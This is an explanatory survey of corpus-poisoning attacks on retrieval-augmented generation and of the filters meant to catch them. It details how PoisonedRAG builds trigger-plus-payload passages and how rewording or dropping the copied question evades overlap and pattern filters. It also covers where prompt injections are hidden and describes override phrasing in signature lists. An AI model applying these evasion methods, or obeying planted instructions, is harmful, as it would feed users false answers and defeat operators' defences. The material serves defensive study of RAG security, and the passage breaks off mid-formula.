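# Paraphrased triggers in poisoned documents: how attackers evade structural filters in retrieval-augmented generation, and what consistency checks change

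## How does a planted document change a model's answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for those relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes its answer from them. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced RAG in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey by Mu, Hu and colleagues. AI search engines and many in-house company assistants now rely on it. The operator can keep answers current, or extend them to private files, by editing the collection instead of changing the model. But this also means that anyone who can add a document to the collection can try to change an answer.

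### From question to answer

Take a harmless question, "What is the highest mountain in Africa?", and a collection made from Wikipedia. Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the articles into short passages and runs each one through an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When the question comes in, the system embeds it too, and the retriever scores every passage T against the question Q:

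score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages (some systems use one for both), and Sim measures how close the two vectors are, usually by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. Much of the research sets k, the retrieval depth, to five. Some systems first re-rank the candidates with a second, finer model. The question and the top-k passages then go into one prompt, and the language model generates the answer "Kilimanjaro".

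This procedure never checks whether a passage is true. It scores each passage by how closely it resembles the question, so a passage that names Mount Kenya as the highest mountain in Africa scores about as well as one that names Kilimanjaro. The model may have learned the right answer in training, but it usually follows the instruction in its prompt to answer from the passages.

### Trigger and payload

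*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard attack on such systems. The attacker picks a target question and a false answer, then writes passages that each have to rank in the top-k for the question and lead the model to the false answer. These aims can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question ranks very high but doesn't supply the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each poisoned passage P by joining two pieces of text end to end, P = S ⊕ I. The trigger S gets the passage into the top-k, and the payload I states the false answer.

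The attacker first has a language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) write a payload, about thirty words in support of the false answer. The attacker then gives the payload to a model as its only context and asks the target question. If the model does not give the false answer, the attacker generates another payload, up to fifty times, though on average one to three attempts were enough.

The trigger depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about it and uses the target question word for word as the trigger, since no text is closer to a question than the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a public one. The attacker starts with the question and adjusts it using gradients until the whole passage scores as high as possible. This takes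 about 26 seconds per passage, while the black-box version takes almost no time.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets that most later work also uses. Natural Questions (NQ) contains real Google search queries and 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and 5.2 million passages. MS MARCO has questions from Bing users and 8.8 million web passages. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset. For each question, they planted five passages and the system retrieved five. The table shows their results with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model. Each cell gives the poison share, which is the fraction of the five retrieved passages that were planted, followed by the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of target questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer.

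| Planted passage | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| Payload only | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| Question and payload (black-box attack) | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

A planted passage containing only the trigger, a copy of the question, fills the top five retrieved results but changes almost no answers. The payload alone works better than expected without a trigger, because a text about the right subject already resembles the question. On HotpotQA, the trigger adds nothing. The attacker therefore sometimes has the least need for the most conspicuous part of the passage. This helps explain why filters that look for a repeated question stop this standard attack but lose most of their effect once the attacker rewords the question.

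When the system retrieves five passages, five planted ones are enough to fill every slot. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five were poisoned and found that the attack success rate rose with the number, becoming very high once a clear majority were poisoned. The attack can also work without a majority. When only five of 50 retrieved passages were planted, the black-box version still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later introduced CorruptRAG, which plants a single passage per question.

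The rates in the bottom row are best treated as historical, because reruns have produced lower ones. In the original experiments, the black-box attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions across eight models, and later papers such as *Architecture Matters* (2026) still quote the figure of over 90%. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured 62% on NQ with GPT-4o-mini, and between 54% and 76% across ten models. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used the original poisoned passages on the full NQ collection, with a different retriever and different models, and measured 79%.

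The other documents in the collection affect an attack's success more than the choice of model does. When Zhang and colleagues added more passages with the correct answer to the NQ collection, the attack success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% when they added still more. In the original collection, the retriever finds only one correct passage for most questions, so five planted passages outnumber it. Attacks should therefore work best on facts that few documents state.

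### False facts and planted instructions

Poisoning of this kind differs from prompt injection, in which the planted text instructs the model to give a certain answer or take a certain action. A PoisonedRAG payload is an ordinary declarative statement that is false. It contains no instruction, so a detector that searches for commands will miss it.

Models also respond differently to planted instructions and planted false facts. Zou and colleagues reached 62% success on NQ with instructions that contained the target question, well below the 97% they reached with false facts. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o-mini, where instructions reached 94% and false facts 62%. They also reported that Anthropic's Claude resisted poisoning markedly better than the other models, but on NQ this advantage was mostly against instructions. Planted instructions succeeded on 65% of questions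 with Claude and on 83% to 94% with the other nine models, whereas black-box PoisonedRAG, which plants false facts, succeeded on 56% with Claude and 54% with GPT-4o.

### What the attacker can and cannot touch

The attacker needs little more than a way to get text into the collection. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. If the collection is drawn from the open web, the attacker can publish a fake news story or set up a website for the purpose. Most outsiders can't add to a company's internal collection, but an employee can.

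In the PoisonedRAG threat model, the attacker cannot read the collection, query the answering model, see its parameters, or change what users ask. Some later work gives the attacker more access. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) allows the attacker to use the system as an ordinary user would and to learn whether a given document reached the model. The attacker still cannot alter the model and can change the index only by adding documents.

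An operator who tracked only average accuracy would not notice such an attack. Zou and colleagues asked a system with black-box poison in its collection 1,000 questions that the attack did not target. The system retrieved planted passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

### How researchers keep score

Suppose an attacker has planted passages for ten target questions. The system gives the attacker's answer to six, answers three correctly, and declines to answer one. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of questions that get the attacker's answer, is 60%. Clean accuracy, the share answered correctly, is 30% with the poison present. If the same system answered eight of the ten correctly before the attack, its clean accuracy without poison is 80%.

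A filter can give each retrieved document a suspicion score and discard those above a threshold. For example, the retriever might return six documents for one question: two poisoned ones that score 0.9 and 0.4, and four legitimate ones that score 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.45, the filter discards one poisoned document and one legitimate one. Its miss rate, the share of poisoned documents it lets through, is 50%, and its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate documents it removes, is 25%. The threshold and these two rates together are the filter's operating point.

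AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The poisoned document scores higher in seven of the eight pairs here, which gives 0.875. If the threshold is moved to 0.95, the filter discards nothing, but AUROC is still 0.875. In a real test, Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical passages with meaningless filler to match the length of legitimate ones. A scorer of their own then missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages at its working threshold, even though its AUROC was 0.953.

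ASR can overstate an attack's success because most studies count any output that contains the false answer. This works tolerably for undefended systems. For GPT-4 on NQ, Zou and colleagues found a success rate of 97% by string matching and 92% by human judgement. String matching is unreliable when a defence leads the model to discuss the evidence, because an answer that mentions the false claim in order to reject it still counts as a success. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) scored the same HotpotQA answers by string matching and with a language model as judge, using one planted passage per question. String matching counted 60 successes in 100 both for the undefended system and for one running a defence called TrustRAG. The judge found that the system endorsed the attacker's answer 35 times without the defence and 11 times with it.

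Refusals distort the ASR in the other direction. A refusal usually counts as a defeated attack, so a defence can approach an ASR of zero by refusing most questions, as *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out. An ASR therefore means little without clean accuracy beside it. The measured rates are also imprecise, because most of these experiments use only about 100 questions. At that sample size, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

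### How much the attacker knows about the defence

Zou and colleagues wrote their passages with no particular defence in mind. Security researchers have long considered such attacks the wrong test of a defence. Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, requires a system to stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. In machine learning, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed why this matters by getting past ten proposed methods for detecting manipulated inputs. Mohanty and colleagues invoke the rule that came out of such work, which is that anyone who proposes a defence should test it against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and changes the attack to get around it.

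In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of how much an attacker knows about the defence. Their defence, also called TRIS, groups the retrieved documents using a second embedding model (the judge model) and applies a structural filter that looks for the question at the start of a document. It can also have a language model answer the question itself and compare each document with that answer.

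| Level | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the defence | Run PoisonedRAG as published |
| 1 | The design, but not its settings | Reword the trigger and write the payload in the style of an encyclopaedia |
| 2 | The judge model as well | Tune passages to rank highly and also to land in the group the judge model keeps |
| 3 | Everything, including the filter's thresholds and the model's own answer | Write a false claim that the checking model finds as plausible as its own answer |

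Bin Munir and colleagues ran experiments only at levels 0 and 1. They call the lack of tests of their defence at levels 2 and 3 the most important remaining limitation of their evaluation. At level 0, with 50 retrieved documents and GPT-3.5-turbo answering, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer on 67% of questions from NQ, 87% from HotpotQA and 64% from MS MARCO.

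## What do filters on retrieved documents look for?

A filter examines each document when it enters the collection or after the retriever picks it, and discards suspicious ones before the answering model reads them. The filters described here check a document's wording, fluency, position among the other retrieved documents, or the way its author encoded it, but not whether it is true. These checks can be enough to catch a standard poisoned passage, because it opens with a copy of the target question and few genuine documents do.

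### Comparing the opening with the question

The structural filter in TRIS, which Bin Munir and colleagues call Layer 2, compares the question with the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each document. It measures the overlap in two ways. Jaccard similarity takes the set A of tokens in the question and the set B of tokens in the opening, and divides the number they share by the number that occur in either:

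J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

N-gram overlap counts shared runs of two or three tokens (bigrams and trigrams), so word order matters. If either measure exceeds 0.8, the filter discards the document. Layer 2 also computes length and repetition patterns, but the stated discard rule uses only the two overlap measures.

The question "How many metres high is the tallest African mountain?" has nine words, all different. A standard poisoned passage repeats the question and then gives the payload, so its first 20 tokens contain those nine words and eleven others. If all 20 are different, the Jaccard score is 9/20 = 0.45, far below the threshold of 0.8. Repeated words would raise the score, but it passes the threshold only if the opening has no more than eleven distinct words. The filter therefore needs the n-gram measure to catch this passage. The opening contains all eight of the question's bigrams,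 so the overlap is 1 if the filter counts the share of the question's bigrams that it finds. An encyclopaedia article on Kilimanjaro might share four words and one bigram with the question in its opening. It would score 4/25 = 0.16 on Jaccard and 1/8 on bigrams, and the filter would keep it.

A case study in the same paper does not fit this arithmetic. For a question about a technology executive, Layer 2 flagged all five poisoned passages with Jaccard scores above 0.9. If the opening has 20 different tokens, a score that high requires a question of at least 19 words, far longer than most questions in NQ. Bin Munir and colleagues do not explain the scores. They may have divided by the number of words in the question alone, which gives 1 for any exact copy, or compared the question with a shorter opening. Anyone rebuilding the filter needs to know which they did, because under the published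 definition the Jaccard test almost never flags a passage when the question is of ordinary length.

The filter would also discard an FAQ entry or a forum thread that opens with the user's exact question. Collections made from Wikipedia contain few such pages, but a company's help centre may contain many. Bin Munir and colleagues tested on subsets of the three standard datasets. They say the most pressing follow-up is to run larger tests, which would show the false-positive rate in real use.

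### Adding up warning signs

Mohanty and colleagues built a broader filter as the first of three stages, or rings, in a defence that is also called TriShieldRAG. Ring 1 gives each document three scores between 0 and 1. The pattern score adds fixed weights for three warning signs:

pattern = min(1, 0.4 × short question + 0.5 × exact question + 0.3 × stock phrase)

Each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. "Short question" means the document has fewer than 400 characters and contains a short sentence that looks like a question. "Exact question" means the document contains the target question word for word. "Stock phrase" covers false claims of authority, such as a reference to verified records.

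The repetition score is a cheap stand-in for a language model's judgement of fluency. It uses the share of words in the document that are distinct, ω, and the share taken up by the most frequent word, ε:

repetition = min(1, 0.6 × (1 − ω) + 2 × max(0, ε − 0.12))

A 50-word passage with 40 distinct words, the most common of which occurs four times, has ω = 0.8 and ε = 0.08, so it scores 0.12. A text would reach 0.5 through low variety alone only if it had fewer than 17 distinct words per 100, far fewer than ordinary prose of this length has.

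The outlier score measures how far the document's embedding lies from the average embedding of the collection, as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Ring 1 then combines the three:

suspicion = max(repetition, pattern, 0.7 × outlier + 0.3 × max(repetition, pattern))

It discards every document with a suspicion of 0.5 or more.

In the tests, this filter used only one of the many kinds of evidence it is designed to weigh, an exact copy of the question. That copy alone gave all 500 standard poisoned passages for NQ a score of exactly 0.500. The passages released with PoisonedRAG do not contain the stock phrases, and the outlier score was zero for every document because the released code never computes the collection's average embedding. Ring 1 caught the 500 passages only because its rule is "0.5 or more" rather than "more than 0.5".

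That single sign was enough against an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. With five planted passages per question and five retrieved, the complete TriShieldRAG system cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1% on NQ, and from 89% to 10% on HotpotQA. Mohanty and colleagues attribute essentially all of the reduction on NQ to Ring 1, which blocked the poison for 99 of 100 NQ questions in every trial. The later rings, which re-rank documents by trust and put the question to three models, had almost no poison left to catch. The remaining 1% is no higher than the system's ordinary error rate, since it gave the attacker's chosen answer to two questions in 100 even when the retrieved set contained no poison.

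Mohanty and colleagues intend Ring 1 to screen documents as they enter the collection, but they treat screening after retrieval as equivalent because it reaches the same decision on each document. The results can still differ, because removing a passage after retrieval leaves the top-k one passage short, whereas screening it out at entry lets the next-ranked document take its place. The exact-copy check also needs a question to compare each document with. After retrieval, the system has the user's question, but at entry the operator would have to supply a list of questions that users might ask.

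### Fluency and exact duplicates

Perplexity filters come from work on malicious prompts, which often contain strings of near-gibberish. A language model gives each word of a text a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity summarises how surprising the text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words and wᵢ is the i-th word. If the model gives every word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent, predictable text has lower perplexity than garbled text. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to RAG by computing the perplexity of every text in the collection with Llama 2 and treating those above a threshold as poisoned.

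A perplexity filter has little to detect in the standard attack, because a capable model wrote the payload and the trigger is an ordinary question. Mohanty and colleagues cite AUROCs of 0.25 on NQ and 0.12 on MS MARCO from the original PoisonedRAG experiments. Both are worse than chance, so the filter tends to rank genuine documents as more suspicious than poisoned ones. On MS MARCO, a poisoned passage had lower perplexity than a genuine one in about 88% of comparisons, since many genuine web passages are clumsier than a model's prose. An operator could discard the most fluent documents instead, but that would also remove well-edited pages, and an attacker could ask the model for rougher prose.

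The gap may not even hold across attacks. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) tested perplexity on a version of RAG that turns documents into a graph of entities and relations. The AUROC was 0.53, practically chance, for poison written by GPT-4o. It was 0.68 for poison from a Llama model, but a threshold that caught 80% of that poison also flagged 60% of the clean text.

Exact-duplicate removal is simpler still. The operator computes a hash of each text, a short code that changes if even one character does, and removes texts with matching hashes. This would stop an attacker who pasted one passage into the collection five times. PoisonedRAG generates each of its five payloads separately, so no two match. In the original experiments, duplicate removal left the attack success rate unchanged. When Mohanty and colleagues combined it with perplexity filtering, the rate fell only from 79% to 77% on NQ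 and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a filter that flags documents whose embedding vectors exceed a threshold length. Some retrievers score documents by dot product, which grows with the vector's length as well as with how closely its direction matches the question's. An attacker who tunes a passage against such a retriever may produce an unusually long vector. The filter is mainly useful against this kind of attack, because the black-box attacker does no tuning and retrievers that use cosine similarity ignore length.

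### Grouping documents by embedding

Layer 1 of TRIS compares the retrieved documents with one another, whereas the filters above judge each document separately. It embeds the 50 retrieved documents again with MiniLM, a small model unrelated to the retriever, and sorts them into three groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means places three centres among the vectors, assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. TRIS keeps the largest group and drops the rest. If no group is clearly the largest, it keeps all the documents.

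Five poisoned passages among 50 cannot form the largest group by themselves. They also make the same claim about the same question, so they often lie close together and away from the rest. The rule does not strictly depend on this pattern, but it fails whenever a poisoned passage resembles the genuine majority closely enough to be grouped with it.

Bin Munir and colleagues measured each layer separately on 100 NQ questions. The table gives the attack success rate for the standard trigger and for the white-box trigger, which the attacker optimises by replacing words. The table excludes Layer 3, the language-model check.

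| Filters in use | Standard trigger | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Layer 1 (grouping) | 33% | 57% |
| Layer 2 (question overlap) | 4% | about 71% |
| Layers 1 and 2 | 3% | 53% |

The approximate figures leave out questions on which a call to a commercial model failed. Against the standard trigger, the overlap filter accounts for nearly all of the protection. Bin Munir and colleagues take the further drop from 4% to 3% as evidence that Layer 1 catches passages that Layer 2 misses. But that is a difference of one question in 100, and elsewhere they treat differences of up to three points as possible noise.

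The overlap filter is almost useless against optimised triggers. Replacing words breaks up the runs of matching words it counts, but the passage still ranks highly for the question. Grouping helps more, but with both layers running, the attack still succeeds on about half of the questions. An attacker who cannot read the retriever's parameters can also get past Layer 2 just by rewording the question.

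Bin Munir and colleagues chose a second embedding model because they expected an attacker to fit a passage to the way the retriever arranges texts, and thought a model that arranges them differently would expose it. To test this, they replaced that model, MiniLM, with Contriever, the retriever's own model. The attack success rate was 32% with MiniLM and 33% with Contriever on NQ, and 44% and 53% on HotpotQA. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they report this as a negative result about their own design. However, the comparison used reworded triggers and did not include triggers optimised for the retriever, against which a second model is most likely to help. With 100 questions per dataset, it also could not rule out a moderate benefit on HotpotQA.

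Grouping also removes many genuine documents. In runs with reworded triggers on NQ, Layer 1 dropped about 17 of the 50 retrieved documents per question. At most five of those could have been poisoned, so it discarded at least 12 of the roughly 45 genuine ones, a false-positive rate of 27% or more. A system that retrieves 50 documents can often do without them, because several of the 50 may contain the answer.

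A system that retrieves only five documents has no such margin. With five documents, the attack succeeded against TRIS on 85% to 93% of NQ questions, and TRIS answered only 9% to 17% correctly under attack. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to K-means, which is unreliable with so few documents. Another probable cause is that five planted passages can fill all five places, leaving no genuine document to keep. When its filters discard every document, TRIS passes the unfiltered set to the model and logs a warning. With ten or more documents, the attack success rate settled at 3% to 4%.

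Planting more passages did not overwhelm the defence in a small test of 25 NQ questions. With 6 to 20 planted passages per question and 50 retrieved, TRIS held the rate at 4%, against about 50% without a defence. Layer 2 inspects each document separately, so 20 copies of the question are no harder for it to catch than five.

In the main comparison, TRIS cut the rate to 3% on NQ, 14% on HotpotQA and 4% on MS MARCO. TrustRAG, which also groups documents by embedding, cut it to 2%, 11% and 20% when Bin Munir and colleagues ran it without its optional language-model check. The two defences are about equal on the Wikipedia questions (NQ and HotpotQA), and TRIS is clearly better on the web passages (MS MARCO).

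### Planted instructions and hidden text

Prompt injection has different signs from a planted false fact. The injected text has to address the model, and attackers often hide it from human readers, so filters search for typical commands and for places where a page can hide text.

A signature list contains phrases and search patterns from known attacks, such as wordings that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions or take on a new role. Simple disguises defeat a plain text search, so Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, first convert what users type to a standard form by replacing look-alike characters, collapsing extra spaces and decoding text in encodings such as Base64. A scanner with a shorter list of patterns checks retrieved documents and either removes a matching passage or marks it as suspect.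 The scan takes about 10 milliseconds.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the scanner together with labels that mark each piece of text as coming from the operator, a document or the user. The combination reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 51.8% and blocked or altered 1.3% of harmless queries. The test mixed planted documents with attacks that users typed directly, which a document scanner cannot check, so the figures do not isolate the scanner's effect on documents.

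Markup clean-up deals with the hiding places. *ResumeShield* (2026), which protects AI systems that screen job applications, sets out a process in four steps:

1. Keep only the text that a web browser would display, and drop hidden elements, comments, metadata and scripts.
2. Delete invisible formatting characters and convert look-alike letters to Latin ones.
3. Replace passages that match known instruction patterns with a visible marker, so that a reviewer can see what the filter removed.
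4. Enclose the remaining text between markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as data.

The order matters because an invisible character inside a word would prevent the pattern search in step 3 from matching that word. Before step 4, the system also deletes any copies of the enclosing markers from the document so that an applicant can't close the enclosure early and place text outside it.

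In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured the two kinds of clean-up separately. They built 6,200 pages styled like social media and planted instructions in five ways: in hidden elements, in text positioned off the screen, in image descriptions, in screen-reader (ARIA) labels, and in text disguised with zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page. They had already told the model in the prompt to ignore instructions in the documents. The table shows how often the model followed one anyway.

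| Hiding place | No filter | Markup clean-up | Character clean-up | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Markup clean-up and character clean-up each work on the hiding places they were written for and do almost nothing elsewhere. Neither has much effect on screen-reader labels. The last column combines both with a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage, and that rule probably accounts for most of the improvement on those labels. Markup clean-up added only 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and character clean-up added only five.

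Visible instructions are harder to remove than hidden ones. Guo and Wei found that 49% of the attacks that still succeeded after filtering used commands in the page's visible text. Another 31% used disguised characters inside code blocks, where character clean-up can miss them. Signature lists can also miss attacks that contain no explicit command. Of the 32 attacks that got past Ahmed and colleagues' complete system, eight were retrieved documents of this kind. One type was an FAQ entry that ended with a remark in parentheses suggesting a different style of reply.

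## What happens when the attacker rewords the trigger?

The overlap filter in TRIS and the first ring of TriShieldRAG both depend on finding the target question inside a planted passage. An attacker who knows this can reword the question or leave it out, and either change gets nearly every planted passage past the filter. The change may also make the passage less likely to be retrieved, because the trigger helps lift it into the top-k. The size of this effect depends mainly on how many passages the system retrieves and how many genuine ones compete for those places.

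### Similar meaning, different words

The retrievers in the TRIS and TriShieldRAG experiments compare embeddings, so two phrasings of one question score about the same even when they share few words. The overlap filter counts only shared words, so an attacker can reword the trigger to lower its overlap score while hardly changing its retrieval score.

In the earlier example about the height of Africa's tallest mountain, a passage that opened with an exact copy of the question scored 0.45 on Jaccard similarity and 1 on bigram overlap, and the bigram score exposed it. Suppose the attacker rewords the question so that three of its nine words and one of its eight bigrams remain, and the rest of the 20-token opening adds no matches. The passage then scores 3/26 = 0.12 on Jaccard and 1/8 = 0.13 on bigrams. The genuine encyclopaedia article scored 0.16 and 0.13. Lowering the filter's threshold from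 0.8 would not help, because any threshold low enough to catch the reworded passage would also discard the genuine article.

A failed defence had already shown that embeddings can match a question to a planted passage even after rewording. Zou and colleagues had the system paraphrase each user's question before searching, so that it would no longer match the copy in the planted passages. The attack still succeeded on 79% to 93% of questions, according to figures cited by Mohanty and colleagues. An attacker who rewords the trigger relies on the same property of embeddings, but changes the planted text instead of the question.

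Rewording the trigger might work less well against a keyword retriever, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, because removing those words would lower a passage's rank as well as its overlap score. However, the payload usually contains the important keywords anyway. Neither the TRIS nor the TriShieldRAG experiments included such a retriever.

### Reworded triggers against TRIS

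Bin Munir and colleagues tested rewording as a level 1 attack, in which the attacker knows the design of TRIS but not its settings. They used 100 questions each from NQ and HotpotQA, planted five passages per question, and retrieved 50 passages for each. On NQ, an average of 4.97 of the five reworded passages reached the top 50, compared with 5.00 for passages containing an exact copy of the question. On HotpotQA, all five reworded passages reached the top 50.

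The overlap filter then removed one document in the NQ test (0.01 per question) and 15 in the HotpotQA test (0.15 per question), out of about 500 planted passages in each. The table shows the effect on the attack success rate.

| Filters in use | NQ, copied question | NQ, reworded | HotpotQA, copied question | HotpotQA, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 45% | 70% | 77% |
| Grouping (Layer 1) | 33% | 32% | 44% | 44% |
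| Grouping and overlap (Layers 1 and 2) | 3% | 32% | 8% | 44% |

The overlap filter adds nothing to grouping when the attacker rewords the question. Grouping works about equally well with or without rewording because it compares embeddings, which rewording barely changes.

Some of these figures come from different runs. The undefended rates are lower than the 67% and 87% in the main comparison, probably because this test retrieved passages live instead of from a cache. In the main comparison, TRIS's rate on HotpotQA with copied questions was 14%, not 8%. These differences are small compared with the increases from 3% to 32% on NQ and from 8% to 44% on HotpotQA.

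In the undefended system, rewording appears to weaken the attack on NQ by ten points and strengthen it on HotpotQA by seven. With 100 questions per dataset, either change could easily be due to chance, so the test gives no good evidence that rewording makes a passage less persuasive once the model reads it.

Grouping offers only partial protection. After both filters, an average of 2.51 of the five planted passages remained on NQ and 2.55 on HotpotQA. Layer 1 discarded about 17 documents per NQ question, but only about 2.5 of them were poisoned, so the poisoned share of the documents fell from 10% to about 8%.

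Clean accuracy was also lower when the poison was reworded. With both filters running, it was 43% on NQ and 34% on HotpotQA, compared with 74% and 58% for TRIS in the main comparison, where the poison contained copied questions.

Bin Munir and colleagues also ran a harsher test on 30 NQ questions, in which they pinned the planted passages to the top of the retrieved set so they were always included. They varied the trigger and the payload separately. To vary the payload, they used five independent phrasings of the false claim instead of five texts built on one template.

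| Planted passages | No defence | Layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied question, standard payloads | 70% | 10% |
| Copied question, varied payloads | 67% | 10% |
| Reworded question, standard payloads | 67% | 57% |
| Reworded question, varied payloads | 70% | 50% |

Varying the payloads didn't help the attacker, because the copied question still opened every passage. Rewording the question restored most of the attack's success. The gap between 57% and 50% is only two questions, too few to tell whether varied payloads help or hurt an attacker who has already reworded the trigger.

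### Leaving the question out

Mohanty and colleagues tested an attack that takes even less work than rewording the trigger, because the attacker writes no new poisoned text. They took the payloads released with PoisonedRAG, left out the target question at the start, and titled each document with an ordinary phrase from its own text instead of that question. The attacker also ran no optimisation and had no access to the retriever.

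Before measuring attack success, Mohanty and colleagues scored every document with Ring 1. Their program would have stopped if any document had reached the blocking threshold, but all 500 documents for each of NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO passed.

The filter failed completely because only the copied question had raised these documents to the threshold of 0.5. Without it, they had only their repetition scores, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.31. Lowering the threshold would not help, because ordinary short texts score in the same range, such as the 50-word passage in the earlier worked example, which scored 0.12.

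Ring 1 also looks for the question word for word, so an attacker who wanted to keep the trigger could presumably have evaded this check by changing a single word. Mohanty and colleagues stress that this attacker needs only the published description of the filter to know what to leave out.

Omitting the question clearly reduced attack success on only one of the two datasets where the effect was measured. With no defence and five retrieved passages, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 56% on NQ and from 89% to 86% on HotpotQA. The drop on NQ is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most a few points. Adding perplexity filtering and duplicate removal left the rates at 56% and 85%. TriShieldRAG's later rings did not make up for the loss of Ring 1.

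The difference between the datasets fits the original PoisonedRAG experiments, in which omitting the question weakened the attack on NQ but not on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions usually connect several named people, places or works. A payload that answers such a question has to name most of them, which probably makes it similar enough to the question to be retrieved without any trigger. Mohanty and colleagues did not measure attack success on MS MARCO, where omitting the question had weakened the original attack the most.

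Even on NQ, rewording the question favours the attacker. It lowers the attack's success rate by 23 points in an undefended system, while TriShieldRAG lowers the success rate by 78 points when the attacker copies the question.

### What the change costs at retrieval

A planted passage that evades the filter has no effect if it drops out of the top-k results. Kumar and Sahaym therefore count an evasion as successful only if the retriever still returns the altered passage for its target question, the passage still contains the false claim, and the filter lets it through. Retrieval survival is the share of altered passages that the retriever still returns for their target questions.

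One test deleted the question from the released PoisonedRAG passages for NQ and changed nothing else. In the shallower of its two settings, the five planted passages for each question competed with the five genuine passages that the Contriever retriever ranks highest, and the system kept the best five of these ten. Deleting the question reduced the average number of planted passages kept from 4.79 to 2.40, and planted passages filled all five places on 14 of 100 questions, down from 86.

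In the other setting, the system used a different retriever and retrieved ten candidates from 24,295 documents. Survival was 0.99 with the question and 0.93 without it, so the deletion removed about one in sixteen of the attacker's retrieved passages, compared with half in the previous setting.

The shallow result matches the shares of planted passages that Zou and colleagues measured on NQ with and without the question. In their experiments, the attack's success rate fell by less than a third when the number of planted passages in the top five halved.

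The number of passages a system retrieves explains much of the difference between the settings. Suppose five planted passages rank first to fifth when they copy the question, and second, fourth, seventh, twelfth and thirty-first when they reword it. After the rewording, a system that retrieves 50 passages returns all five, one that retrieves ten returns three, and one that retrieves five returns two.

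The TRIS figure of 4.97 out of five therefore shows only that rewording rarely pushes a passage below fiftieth place. It does not distinguish a fall of one place from a fall of forty. Attackers can reword the trigger to evade filters with almost no loss of retrieval when a system retrieves fifty passages, but this result does not apply to a system that retrieves five.

Retrieving more passages can also work against the attacker, because five planted passages can take up at most 10% of a top 50, and the genuine passages around them may state the correct answer. With copied questions on NQ, the attack succeeded on 55% of questions in the live TRIS test and on 79% in the TriShieldRAG test, which retrieved only five passages. The two tests used different models and retrievers, so retrieval depth may not explain the whole gap.

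Collection size matters because any genuine document could outrank the planted passage. The full NQ collection has about 2.7 million passages, 110 times as many as the small collection in Kumar and Sahaym's test. If the small collection were a random sample of the full one, a planted passage outranked by one genuine passage in the small collection would be outranked by about 110 in the full one. The real increase would be smaller, because researchers often include the passages most relevant to the test questions in a small collection. Kumar and Sahaym still expect survival to fall below 0.93 in a collection of millions. The TRIS test also used only a subset of Wikipedia, so both its depth and the size of its collection made survival easy.

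The search index can give the attacker back some of this loss. Comparing a question with millions of vectors is slow, so large systems use approximate indexes that search only the most promising parts of the collection. These sometimes miss a genuine passage, but they seldom miss a planted one, which lies close to the question. Mohanty and colleagues express the effect on the poison share as

poison share = n / (n + r × (k − n))

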